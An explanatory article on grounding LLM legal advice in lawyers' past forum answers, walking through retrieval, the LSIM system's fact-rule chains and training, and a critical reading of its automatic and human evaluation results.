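# Basing AI legal advice on lawyers' past answers: how it works and what the tests show

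## What it means to ground legal advice in past lawyers' answers

Grounding legal advice in past lawyers' answers means supplying a large language model (LLM) with some of those answers when it replies to a new legal question. An LLM is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and writes its replies word by word. A search program first looks through an answer bank, a collection of questions from the public and lawyers' replies to them, and copies the few closest entries into the model's input. The model then writes a new reply. Researchers propose this because models without such material tend to describe laws that do not exist or give advice too general to act on.

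Many people are exposed to both failures. In a survey by the legal software company Clio, nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46 percent said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer (Davies, 2026, *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*).

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how often models invent law. On direct, checkable questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, the models of that time answered falsely between 58% of the time (ChatGPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2). Those rates are now mostly of historical interest, and models have since improved, though not steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models by having them draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its case citations,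 the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. These figures count citations in drafted documents, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2024 rates. They also leave out real cases cited for something the court never held.

Advice too general to use is harder to count. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave scenarios from 65 court rulings to 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026. The chatbots referred the user to a lawyer or a legal aid organization in 81.0% of replies, or 61.5% if only firm recommendations count. But 58.4% of replies went beyond general legal information into what US courts treat as advice on one person's situation. At least 39% of replies must therefore have done both, so chatbots now often give advice along with a referral instead of only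 a referral. Newer models give advice more often, and there is weaker evidence that they refer people to lawyers less often (p = 0.077).

A reply can also be generic because the question left out a fact that decides the case. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three advanced models on Chinese civil-law questions with such a fact missing. The models gave generic advice that ignored the gap in 19.7% to 32.0% of replies and simply predicted the verdict in 34.4% to 41.3%. They told the user that information was missing in only 4.2% to 7.3%.

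AI can still do some legal work well. In a test by the evaluation company Vals AI (2025), AI products scored above the lawyers' baseline on 75% of the legal research questions. But the test covered research with sources, not answering from memory.

### Finding the closest past question

Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, means searching a collection for relevant text and adding it to the model's prompt (the text the model receives) before the model answers. The search must be able to match "my landlord kept my deposit" with "owner refuses to refund security money", which describe the same problem but share almost no words. It usually does this by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate program, the encoder, is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

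To compare two lists, the search program can compute their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the ranking. Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back, and the encoder turns the question into (2, 1, 2), which has length 3.

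| Past question | Embedding | Length | Product with the new question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Landlord won't return my deposit" | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| "Landlord wants me out over late rent" | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 0 + 3 + 8 = 11 | 11 / (3 × 5) = 0.73 |

The deposit question ranks first. The eviction question has the larger raw product only because its list is longer, and dividing by length removes that advantage.

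Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, turned this kind of ranking into a recipe. Encode every stored question, encode the new one, score each pair, keep the highest few, and paste those questions with their answers in front of the new question. On 100 general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 46.0% exactly right with the ten closest examples in its prompt and 31.0% with the ten farthest. (That comparison used straight-line distance between embeddings instead of the cosine.)

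Results also depend on the encoder, because its training determines which texts count as similar. In a test of telling positive film reviews from negative ones, accuracy was 91.99% with a general encoder, 93.43% when the encoder had further training on the same kind of task, and 90.20% when the further training was on general sentence comparison. This dependence is a concern for law because a deposit question from Kansas and one from Tennessee can have nearly identical embeddings even though different rules govern them.

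### In-context examples and retraining

A worked question and answer in the prompt is called an in-context example. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a short prompt that pairs "the sea" with "la mer" and "the window" with "la fenêtre", then ends with "cheese". A capable model continues with "fromage", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate into French.

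In symbols, let x be the new question, C the examples, and y the answer, made up of words y₁, y₂ and so on. The model assigns the answer a probability one word at a time:

p(y | C, x) = p(y₁ | C, x) × p(y₂ | C, x, y₁) × …

Changing C changes every factor on the right, and therefore which answer is likely, but it does not alter the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes those parameters. *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as taking a model that has already learned from general text and training it further on data for a particular task.

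If a statute changes and an old answer becomes wrong, the operator of an answer bank can delete it so that it no longer appears in users' prompts. There is no comparably simple way to remove the answer from a model that was fine-tuned on it. With an answer bank, a reviewer can also see which past answers went into a prompt, though not how much they influenced the model's response.

### Statutes, court decisions and lawyers' answers

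A legal retrieval system can search different kinds of legal text. Statutes carry the authority of the legislature, but they state rules in general terms, so somebody still has to work out how the rules apply. Court decisions apply rules to facts that a court has found, and give reasons. In common-law countries like the United States, they can also bind later courts under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, which is why Dahl and colleagues regard a misstatement of binding case law as something no lawyer can tolerate.

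Even a court precedent binds only some courts, and only in cases with similar facts. Davies, a practicing lawyer, describes a chatbot offering a Tennessee ruling to someone who faces a charge in Kansas. Before using that ruling, a lawyer has to read what it held, check whether Kansas has the same rule, and compare the facts of the two cases.

A lawyer's earlier answer carries much less authority than a court decision. It binds nobody, including the lawyer who wrote it. No opponent argued the other side, no court found the facts, and the lawyer may have worked from a single paragraph written by a stranger. People call such answers precedents because they resemble cases in structure, with facts, a conclusion and usually an underlying rule. *Elevating Legal LLM Responses* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, proposes viewing a user's question and a lawyer's reply as "a complete legal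 case". "Lawyer precedent" is a usable label so long as it means only an earlier answer to a similar question.

A lawyer's past answer tells one particular person what to do, so it is useful to the next person only if their situations match in the ways that matter. Yuan, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Legal Knowledge to the Public by Constructing a Legal Question Bank*, built a related resource in Hong Kong for the general public, where each stored question leads to a page explaining a piece of law in plain language.

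### Three ways a past answer could help

Yao and colleagues' system matches questions by their facts and legal rules as well as their meaning. One of their examples illustrates what people hope to gain from using past answers. A user wrote that a friend had been accused of touching a child years earlier, and asked whether the friend could sue the accuser to clear his name. The lawyer advised keeping silent and getting a lawyer before talking to the police. Llama 2, with no past answers in its prompt, recommended a criminal lawyer and raised the possibility of a defamation suit, but did not mention keeping silent.

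The search then found an older question from a step-parent facing a similar accusation. A lawyer had told that person to "keep your mouth shut", hire an attorney the same day and have no contact with the girl. With this material in the prompt, the system's reply advised staying silent, having no contact with the accuser and hiring a defense attorney.

The older reply might have supplied legal content that the model lacked, or shown it how a lawyer answers, briefly and with the instruction first. It might also have pointed the model to the issue that matters, since the user asked about suing when the danger was a prosecution. This last explanation seems the best in this case, because the older reply cites no law and a suspect's right to silence is well known. But this is one case, and the system also gave the model a short list of key facts and rules, so the change may not come from the past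 answer alone.

A fair test would swap the similar past answers for something else and see how much of the improvement survives.

| If past answers help because they… | Swap in lawyers' answers to unrelated questions | Swap in the text of the relevant law | Swap in a bare list of issues to address |
|---|---|---|---|
| supply legal content | Gain disappears | Gain mostly stays | Gain mostly disappears |
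| show how a lawyer answers | Gain mostly stays | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| point to the issue that matters | Gain disappears | Gain partly stays, because the choice of law hints at the issue | Gain mostly stays |

Research outside law gives some reason to expect that much of the effect of past answers comes from how they are written. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that giving the examples random labels, many of them wrong, barely hurt performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The format of the examples and the kind of text in them mattered more. *LittleLearner* (2026) reports a similar finding for a small model whose training was deliberately limited. Its output length followed the style of the examples, but on material beyond fifth grade it scored 5.9% with the best-performing style and 6.0% with no examples. Examples can bring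 out what a model has already learned, but these did not contain the missing knowledge, and the model did not acquire it. The result does not transfer directly to law because a past legal answer sometimes does contain the missing rule.

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, come closer to the kind of test needed for law. They gave three older models 21 essay questions in three versions: alone, with sample answers from other years' exams, and with both the sample answers and the relevant statutes. Law faculty graded the results. The graders criticized the format in 10 of 36 sets of comments when the models had only the question, and in 2 of 32 when the models also had sample answers. Criticism of how the models applied law to facts changed little, from 13 of 36 sets to 10 of 32. Graders noted missing or wrong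 statutes in 11 of 32 sets with sample answers alone, and in 6 of 36 with the statutes added.

The sample answers mostly affected the manner of the responses and the statutes mostly affected their content, roughly as one would predict. The split wasn't clean, though, since Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 22.3 points out of 100 to 30.4 with sample answers alone. It then rose to 37.1 with statutes, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. One of the researchers had also picked the statutes by hand, using other people's answers to the exam as a guide, so the selection itself may have revealed some of the issues.

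Past answers should help most with identifying the legal issue when the person asking does not know what to mention. Zhang and colleagues had 16 undergraduates read real cases for two minutes and then write to a legal assistant from memory. Law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%, in messages of similar length. The study is small, but a past answer might close this sort of gap. Davies gives the example of a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. A chatbot might find the right paragraph of the contract, but a lawyer would also ask how she responded to the supplier once she heard that the goods would be late. An earlier answer that raised this point could prompt the model to raise it too.

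Correct examples can also make a model's answers worse. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) define an example's usefulness as how much it reduces the model's expected error, so a negative number means the example made things worse. They then altered examples while keeping them all correct. In a sentiment task, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" and updated the label to match. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below the model's accuracy with no examples. By analogy, a past answer could be right for the person who received it and still mislead the model about someone whose facts differ in one respect. A past answer can supply the right law or point to the right issue only if the search finds a question that matches in the respect that matters. A close match is much less important for showing the model how a lawyer answers.

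### How the automatic scores work

Paying lawyers to grade hundreds of answers is expensive, so researchers often use automatic scores that compare the model's text with a reference answer, in this field usually a lawyer's actual reply. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the lawyer wrote "say nothing and call a lawyer" (six words) and the model wrote "call a lawyer today and say nothing" (seven), the longest shared sequence is "call a lawyer" (three). That is 3/6 = 0.50 of the reference (recall) and 3/7 = 0.43 of the model's text (precision). The two are usually combined as a harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 3 / (6 + 7) = 0.46.

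METEOR depends less on word order. It matches individual words wherever they occur, can count word stems and synonyms as matches, gives recall more weight than precision, and lowers the score when the matches are scattered. All six of the lawyer's words appear in the model's sentence, so the original METEOR formula gives the pair about 0.92. BERTScore compares embeddings instead of spellings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word and depends on the surrounding sentence. BERTScore pairs every word with its closest counterpart in the other text by cosine similarity and averages the results in both directions, so a paraphrase can score well with few words in common. Papers usually print all three scores multiplied by 100. Each score measures how close an answer is to one particular text, which may not reflect whether the answer is legally correct.

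## A system that finds similar questions by their facts and legal rules

Yao and colleagues' Logical-Semantic Integration Model (LSIM) compares questions by their general meaning, as an ordinary embedding search does, and also by short lists of the facts and legal rules involved. Legal reasoning applies rules to facts, and a search by meaning alone can miss that structure. LSIM predicts such a list for a new question, uses it to help find three similar questions in an answer bank, and gives an LLM the list, the similar questions and the lawyers' answers to them. In Yao and colleagues' tests, LSIM beat ordinary embedding searches on nearly every automatic score.

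### The answer bank

Yao and colleagues collected 16,190 questions about criminal law and 20,400 replies from Justia, a US legal website where lawyers answer the public's questions for free. The questions average 67 words and the replies 40. The researchers put 12,952 of the questions in the answer bank, used 2,590 to train the search, and kept 648 for testing. Some questions drew replies from several lawyers, but LSIM's formulas pair each question with a single answer, and the researchers don't explain how they chose it.

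A 40-word reply can still be specific. In one published sample, a poster in Florida complained that a stepson had kicked them and defaced the house with a marker, but a police officer refused to act because the poster had never adopted the boy. The lawyer named the two crimes, criminal mischief and battery, cited the Florida statute for each, and said that neither has an exception based on adoption. In another sample, a user asked whether a friend could take the blame for an unregistered gun. The lawyer replied that, as far as they knew, Florida doesn't require gun registration, so there was probably no charge.

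Justia states on its page *Top Lawyers Answering Legal Questions (All Time)* that no reply on the forum is legal advice, which "must be tailored to the specific circumstances of each case". It also warns users not to act on a reply without consulting a lawyer authorized to practice where they live. LSIM gives these replies to an LLM as examples of how to advise other people.

### Where the facts and rules come from

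LSIM describes each question with a fact-rule chain, a short ordered list of labels called nodes. A node can be a fact, such as "illegal search", or a rule, such as "Fourth Amendment". The nodes come from a graph, a large network that links related nodes. Yao and colleagues built the graph following a method from *Knowledge-Infused Legal Wisdom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

Wu and colleagues built a dataset from 24,364 US criminal court decisions. The decisions averaged about 7,700 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for many models of the time. For each decision, an LLM listed the facts that influenced the court, the rules that applied, and the links between them. A link could show that one fact depends on another, or that a fact complies with or violates a rule. The researchers prompted the LLM to keep the facts general, such as "Damages", and the rules brief, such as "Contract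 Law", and to ignore the outcome of the case. They then merged the graphs of individual cases into one, so that a fact from one case leads to facts that appeared beside it in others. Three legal professionals reviewed the dataset, including the merged graph.

The D3LM system uses this graph to choose what to ask a user. It finds a fact that the user has not mentioned but that often matters in similar cases, and turns it into a question. In the paper's example, a defendant is accused of robbing someone and shooting a security guard, and the description omits a hospital record that places her elsewhere at the time. D3LM selects the node "Alibi" and generates a question about whether she can confirm her whereabouts. Once it receives the hospital record, its answer is that she is not guilty, which matches the court's verdict. GPT-4, given the incomplete description, only lists the serious charges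 she faces.

To train D3LM, Wu and colleagues hid facts from real cases and rewarded the system for choosing useful ones:

reward = P + 0.5 × S

P is a model's estimate of the probability that the chosen fact is one of the hidden ones. S is the share of ten questions about the court's conclusion that an LLM can answer correctly once the description includes the chosen fact. For example, if P = 0.6 and S = 0.8, the reward is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The reward is therefore higher for facts that help explain the result, as well as for facts that were in the original case.

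LSIM uses its graph differently. For each training question, an LLM picks one to four connected nodes that fit the question. It separately picks one to four that fit the lawyer's answer. If the graph has no exact match, the most similar node takes its place. Yao and colleagues set the limit at four after finding that four were enough to cover the main content of a question or answer. They print three examples:

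| What the user asks | Nodes from the question | Nodes from the lawyer's answer | What the lawyer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a court sentence a "range 1" offender as "range 2" after a second felony? | criminal history, prior conviction, sentence enhancement | appeal, sentencing guidelines | Yes, possibly. An appeal is available, but only after a motion for a new trial |
| Can someone use text messages as evidence in court? | evidence | evidence admissibility | Yes, if the messages are relevant and a witness can authenticate them |
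| Is having only a meth pipe possession of the drug or of paraphernalia? | evidence, possession | controlled substance, criminal law | It depends on whether a laboratory finds meth in the pipe |

The sentencing example best shows what a chain might add. The user asked only whether the sentence was legal, and the lawyer also explained how to challenge it. If LSIM can predict "appeal" from the question alone, it can search for past questions where an appeal was at issue, even though the user never used the word.

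### Predicting the lawyer's part of the chain

A new question has no lawyer's answer to extract nodes from, so LSIM predicts them. It starts with the question's own nodes, which an encoder called BERT turns into an embedding, the current state sₜ. A small program called the policy network then gives each possible next node nₜ a probability, written π(nₜ | sₜ). LSIM selects a node using these probabilities, adds it to the chain, encodes the longer chain and repeats the process. It stops after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if no valid node remains.

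In training, each choice earns a reward:

rₜ = 1 if nₜ is in the lawyer's chain, and 0 otherwise

The aim is to maximize the expected total, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T, where T is the last step.

The chain for the person with the pipe starts with "evidence, possession". If the network adds "controlled substance", it scores 1 because that node is in the lawyer's chain. If it then adds "criminal law", it scores another 1, for a total of 2, and the chain has all four nodes. If it had added "appeal" first instead, it would have scored 0 for that choice, and "appeal" would have stayed in the chain and influenced the next choice.

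The training method is REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes choices more likely when reward follows them. In a simplified example with invented probabilities, the network takes one step and chooses "controlled substance" with probability 0.20, "search warrant" with probability 0.50 or "appeal" with probability 0.30. Each node has a raw score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If the network chooses "controlled substance" and receives a reward of 1, REINFORCE with a step size of 1 raises that node's score by 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and lowers the other two by 0.50 and 0.30. The new probabilities are about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. If the network had chosen "search warrant" and received a reward of 0, the basic version of the algorithm would have changed nothing, so the network can't learn until it happens to make a choice that is rewarded.

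Yao and colleagues chose REINFORCE because it maximizes reward over the whole chain, which they say suits legal reasoning, where each step builds on earlier ones. The reward gives this argument little support because it depends only on whether each node appears somewhere in the lawyer's list, so the same nodes earn the same total in any order. A simpler program that predicts which labels will appear in the answer would have almost the same goal. The researchers did not compare the two, so it's unclear whether reinforcement learning helps.

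The reward is also the same for every correct node. "Criminal law" fits every question in a criminal-law collection, so it can't help tell them apart, yet it gets the same reward as "controlled substance". If the label is common in the lawyers' chains, the network can gain reward by adding it to almost every question.

The chain also omits the point on which the lawyer's answer depends, which is whether there is residue in the pipe. "Evidence, possession, controlled substance, criminal law" would fit a question about pills in a friend's car just as well. The printed chains leave out the links in the graph too, such as the one showing that a fact violates a rule. They look more like subject headings in a library catalog than a line of reasoning. Such headings can still improve a search, but readers would expect more from a system with "logical" in its name.

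When D3LM predicts that an alibi matters, it generates a question for the user, who can answer that there wasn't one. LSIM puts its predictions straight into the search and the prompt, so the user can't correct them. A wrong prediction about the legal topic may do little harm, but wrongly predicting "prior conviction" adds a false fact about the user. Yao and colleagues list the lack of interaction with the user among LSIM's limitations.

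### Scoring the past questions

LSIM next produces two embeddings for each question, one of its text and one of its predicted chain, and joins them end to end:

e = [h_chain, h_text]

If the chain's embedding were (1, 0, 2) and the text's were (2, 1, 2), the joined list would be (1, 0, 2, 2, 1, 2). LSIM does the same for every question in the answer bank. It predicts those questions' chains too, although it could have taken them from the lawyers' answers.

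It then joins the new question's list to a past question's list and passes the result through a small neural network:

x₁ = tanh(W₁[e_new, e_past] + b₁)
x₂ = tanh(W₂x₁ + b₂)
x₃ = tanh(W₃x₂ + b₃)
p = W₄x₃ + b₄

The W's and b's are numbers set in training, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The result, p, is the relevance score. Unlike cosine similarity, this score depends on training, which could give the chain more or less weight than the text. For each new question, LSIM has to run the network once per stored question, or 12,952 times, but the network is small enough that this isn't a serious burden.

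To train it, the researchers needed examples of good and bad matches. They had an LLM rate how similar past questions were to each training question, on a scale from 0 to 5. The past question with the highest rating became the positive example, c⁺, and the one with the lowest became the negative example, c⁻. Training then reduces the margin ranking loss:

L = max(0, α − p(q, c⁺) + p(q, c⁻))

Here q is the training question, and α is the margin, the amount by which the good match should outscore the bad one. Yao and colleagues don't report their value of α, so this example uses α = 1 and two invented scores. For the question about the meth pipe, the network gives 0.8 to a past question about residue in a pipe and 0.3 to one about a detective taking a phone. The loss is max(0, 1 − 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.5. The good match already scores higher, but the gap is only 0.5, so training pushes the two scores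 further apart. The loss reaches zero when the gap reaches 1.

Using only the highest-rated and lowest-rated questions makes the training task fairly easy. In a bank of 12,952 questions, the lowest-rated one will usually have nothing to do with the new question, so the network is trained to separate a good match from an irrelevant one. In use, it has to pick the best three from perhaps dozens of drug-possession questions, where one fact can change the answer. Pairs in which both questions closely resembled the new one would have been better training for this.

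The labeling is also hard to reproduce from the description. Rating every stored question against every training question would take about 33.5 million comparisons, and the researchers don't say whether they made them all or started from a shorter list. They also don't name the LLM that did the rating, but they have released their code and data.

LSIM ranks stored questions by comparing them with the new question, and it uses the lawyers' answers only after the search is over. A stored question with a careless answer therefore ranks as high as it would with an excellent one.

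### The prompt

LSIM puts the three highest-scoring past questions in the prompt, along with their lawyers' answers. Yao and colleagues chose three partly to follow earlier work and partly because prompt length was limited. At the dataset's average lengths, three questions and answers total 3 × (67 + 40) = 321 words. Current models accept far longer prompts, so length is no longer a good reason to stop at three, although further matches could be less relevant.

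The LLM receives brief instructions to provide legal advice using the logical structure of the question, similar questions from other users, and "the responses given by real lawyers". For the person with the pipe, the LLM would get the question, a few labels such as "possession" and "controlled substance", and three other people's questions with the lawyers' answers.

The instructions don't cover checking whether a past answer fits the new user's facts, handling disagreement among the three lawyers, or setting aside a poor match. A capable model may do some of this anyway, but the instruction to "use this information" encourages it to follow the past answers. This is risky because the search always returns three results, even if they are all weak matches.

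Yao and colleagues trained only the policy and scoring networks, and ran LSIM with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. All three models are now old, but the same search could supply a prompt to a current model.

### What the relevance labels measure

The most questionable choice in LSIM is the prompt used to produce its training labels. It told the LLM to rate the similarity of two questions from 0 (completely different) to 5 (exactly the same), "focusing specifically on the events described in each legal question". The prompt did not mention legal issues or whether the answer to one question would help with the other.

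This works against the purpose of the system, because LSIM gives its scoring network information about legal rules but then trains the network to match ratings based on events. For example, of two men who each shoved somebody in a bar, one might ask whether he can claim self-defense and the other whether he can have his conviction removed from his record. The events are nearly identical, so an LLM that follows the instruction should give the pair a high rating, but the answer to one question is almost useless for the other. Conversely, a man accused of burglary and a woman accused of selling drugs may both want to know whether the police needed a warrant to search their phones. A lawyer's answer to either one could help the other, although the events have little in common.

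Comparing events is reasonable because most people who post on Justia describe what happened without knowing which rule applies, and similar events often raise similar legal issues. An LLM can also compare two stories without knowing any state's law. The chain can still help if its labels tend to go with certain kinds of events.

But the researchers could have used a more direct label, because they had a lawyer's answer for each of the 2,590 people in the training set. They could have put a past answer in the prompt, let the LLM reply, and measured whether its reply came closer to the lawyer's. This would have taken more computation and made the search depend on how well the automatic scores measure good advice, but it would have trained the search to find past answers that help the LLM rather than similar stories.

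### Location

The dataset samples that Yao and colleagues print include a location column, with entries such as California and Florida, but LSIM, as they describe it, never uses the location. It doesn't limit the search to the user's state, and its scoring formulas have no term for place. The chains don't distinguish between states either, because labels as broad as "criminal law" are the same everywhere. The final prompt to the LLM contains only past questions and answers, so it indicates that an answer came from Florida only if the user or the lawyer mentioned the state.

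In the pipe example, the lawyer told the user that if the government could scrape any meth out of the pipe, it could charge possession of the drug. Minnesota's law on fifth-degree possession makes an exception for "a residual amount" of a drug in paraphernalia (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025). If someone in Minnesota described the same arrest in the same words, LSIM would give the question the same chain and find the same past answer, even though the law there is different.

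It would probably be better to search the whole answer bank and favor the user's own state than to search only within that state. The system could print the location beside each past answer, with an instruction to check whether the rule is the same. The dataset already records locations, so this would be easy to try. Searching only one state would shrink the bank a great deal. If the 12,952 questions were spread evenly over 50 states, each state would have about 259, and small states probably have far fewer. Yao and colleagues warn that LSIM may do worse where there are few relevant cases to retrieve. A strict filter would also discard advice that holds nearly everywhere, such as not talking to the police without a lawyer.

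Some of the same researchers published a different system in the same month. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires users to choose their location when they ask a question. It then checks whether important facts are missing, uses a fact-rule graph similar to LSIM's to predict which ones, and offers the user multiple-choice questions about them. This deals with two of LSIM's weaknesses, since the user supplies the location and can correct a wrong guess about the facts. The system retrieves laws instead of lawyers' past answers. The published retrieval formula includes the question, the follow-up questions and the user's choices, but not the location, so it isn't clear how the system narrows its search to the right state.

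In a blind comparison, 100 users rated the accuracy of Intelligent Legal Assistant at 4.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for GPT-4o, and 90% preferred it to the three alternatives. Users can judge whether an answer addresses their situation, but most don't know enough law to tell whether it is legally correct. The comparison also tested the whole system, so it didn't measure how much asking for a location helped.

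*GLEAR* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also starts from past questions but replaces LSIM's labels with links to actual law. Its graph connects past questions to court cases and to articles of Chinese statutes. For a new question, GLEAR finds five similar past questions and then looks for routes between them through the graph. Every route passes through at least one case or article, because the graph has no direct links between questions. GLEAR describes the three strongest routes in the prompt. This can give the model a particular article to apply, which a reader can also look up, instead of a label LSIM might supply, such as "criminal law".

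GLEAR would need changes to work in the United States. Its statutes are national codes, so it doesn't have to choose among the laws of 50 states. Its past questions are also less authentic than Justia's, because Sun and colleagues had an LLM, DeepSeek-V3, write many of them from court cases. Questions written that way may include the facts that mattered to the court, which real users often leave out.

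## What happened when that system was tested on 648 questions

Yao and colleagues tested LSIM on the 648 Justia questions they had set aside. Three LLMs answered each question with and without past answers in the prompt, and the researchers measured how closely each reply resembled the one a lawyer had posted. Replies written with LSIM resembled the lawyers' answers more than replies written with ordinary searches did, and three legal professionals also rated them higher in a blind evaluation. But LSIM differs from those searches in several ways, so the results don't show which difference helped.

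### The automatic scores

Each model first answered from the question alone, then with help from each of ten ordinary searches, one at a time. These ranged from BM25, an older method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which compares embeddings. The table uses text-embedding-3-large as the ordinary search because it had the best METEOR and ROUGE-L scores of the ten with every model. The last column shows the share of LSIM's total gain that this search already achieved.

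| Model | Score | No retrieval | Best ordinary search | LSIM | Ordinary search's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | METEOR | 17.09 | 18.03 | 20.55 | 27% |
| | ROUGE-L | 12.09 | 12.93 | 14.52 | 35% |
| | BERTScore | 81.24 | 81.62 | 83.12 | 20% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | METEOR | 17.13 | 18.62 | 21.00 | 39% |
| | ROUGE-L | 10.62 | 12.53 | 14.74 | 46% |
| | BERTScore | 81.91 | 82.52 | 83.23 | 46% |
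| GPT-4o | METEOR | 17.92 | 18.69 | 21.54 | 21% |
| | ROUGE-L | 11.46 | 12.01 | 12.94 | 37% |
| | BERTScore | 81.60 | 82.04 | 82.68 | 41% |

With Llama 3, ordinary retrieval raised METEOR by 1.49 points and LSIM added another 2.38. Ordinary retrieval accounts for the smaller part of the gain in all nine rows, except on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighboring words. On ROUGE-2, text-embedding-3-large achieved 59% of the gain with Llama 3 and all of it with GPT-4o, where LSIM only matched it.

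Chance probably doesn't explain LSIM's lead on METEOR. The models ran with a setting that makes their wording vary, and each figure is the average of three runs. Yao and colleagues don't report how much the runs differed. But with each model, the ten ordinary searches scored within a point of one another on METEOR, and LSIM beat the best of them by at least 2.38 points.

It's harder to tell how much the lead matters to a user. Suppose a lawyer's reply has 40 words, the dataset's average, and the model's has 240. Llama 3's three ROUGE-L scores would then mean that its replies shared about 15, 18 and 21 words, in the same order, with the lawyer's. But the score would rise by about as much if the model still shared only 15 words and cut its reply from 240 words to 160, since 2 × 15 / (40 + 160) = 0.15. A model could do that by dropping filler, without changing its advice. The researchers don't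 report how long the models' replies were, so it isn't possible to tell whether better advice or shorter replies raised the scores.

The order of the models suggests that reply length affects the scores. Without retrieval, GPT-4o scored 11.46 on ROUGE-L and Llama 2 scored 12.09, although GPT-4o was a much stronger model. With LSIM, the gap widened, to 12.94 against 14.52. On METEOR, however, GPT-4o came first both with and without LSIM. Longer replies from GPT-4o would produce this pattern, because they tend to contain more of the lawyer's words, which METEOR weights heavily, while every extra word lowers ROUGE-L. Whatever the cause, ROUGE-L is a poor guide to which model gives better legal advice, since it ranks GPT-4o below Llama 2. It may still be useful for comparing two prompts given to the same model, if the replies are about equally long.

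### The blind rating

The ratings by legal professionals are better evidence because they don't depend on resemblance to one posted reply. Three professionals independently gave scores from 1 to 5 to replies from Llama 3 alone, Llama 3 with text-embedding-3-large, and Llama 3 with LSIM. They saw the replies in random order and didn't know which method had produced each one.

| What the raters judged | Llama 3 alone | With ordinary search | With LSIM |
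|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct, with no factual errors) | 4.08 | 4.35 | 4.65 |
| Specificity (addresses the particular issue) | 4.33 | 4.35 | 4.47 |
| Adoptability (useful enough to give directly to a user) | 4.25 | 4.41 | 4.65 |

Ordinary retrieval did relatively well on accuracy, accounting for 0.27 of the total gain of 0.57. More surprisingly, the raters gave Llama 3 alone 4.33 out of 5 for specificity, even though Yao and colleagues built LSIM partly because LLMs give generalized answers. LSIM raised that score by 0.14, the smallest gain of the three measures. Either generic advice was less of a problem on these questions than the researchers expected, or the raters were lenient about it.

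Yao and colleagues don't say how many replies the professionals rated, how much the ratings varied, or how often the raters agreed. They say only that the three "independently scored all the results", which could mean all 648 questions or a small sample. This makes a big difference. If the ratings had a standard deviation of s and each method's average came from n replies, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be roughly:

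s × √(2 / n)

Take s = 0.8, an invented but plausible figure. With 20 replies per method the standard error is 0.25, and LSIM's lead of 0.30 over ordinary search on accuracy could easily be chance. With 648 replies it is 0.04, and the lead would be beyond reasonable doubt. (Rating the same questions under each method should make the comparison somewhat more precise than this.)

The raters also didn't score the lawyers' own replies alongside the others, so it's unclear whether 4.65 is close to what a lawyer on Justia would get or above it. A 200-word answer could well outscore a correct 20-word one. And because the raters scored only Llama 3's replies, there are no human ratings to show that LSIM improved GPT-4o.

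### Three published examples

Yao and colleagues print three full comparisons, all using Llama 2. They presumably chose examples that show LSIM at its best, so we can't use these to judge how often it helps. The examples do illustrate the kind of help the researchers had in mind. In two of them, LSIM's reply also contains mistakes.

In the case of the friend accused of touching a child, the model evidently used the past answer. LSIM's reply recommends "a competent attorney" and advises against contact, as the lawyer had done in answering the step-parent. The lawyer who answered the new question mentioned neither competence nor contact, and neither did Llama 2 when it had no past answers. The most important advice in the reply, to keep silent, probably also came from the past answer.

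ROUGE would barely reflect this improvement. The lawyer's reply to the friend has 48 words. Counting exact matches by hand gives 16 in Llama 2's unassisted reply and 16 in LSIM's. LSIM's reply gained matches for "silent" and two uses of "allegations", but lost "law", "lawyer" and "them". The replies are 98 and 96 words long, so the basic word-overlap score is 0.22 for both, even though only the first might have led a man to talk to the police. BERTScore might do better because it compares meanings, but the researchers don't give scores for single examples.

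In the second example, a woman had pressed charges against her boyfriend, including kidnapping and aggravated assault, and now wanted to drop them. The lawyer told her that she no longer could, because the case belonged to the district attorney, and that very few prosecutors would drop charges this serious. Llama 2 alone told her that she had "the right to drop the charges" at any time, though it added that the state might proceed anyway. LSIM corrected this legal error, saying that she might not have the authority to drop the charges and that the decision was now the prosecutor's.

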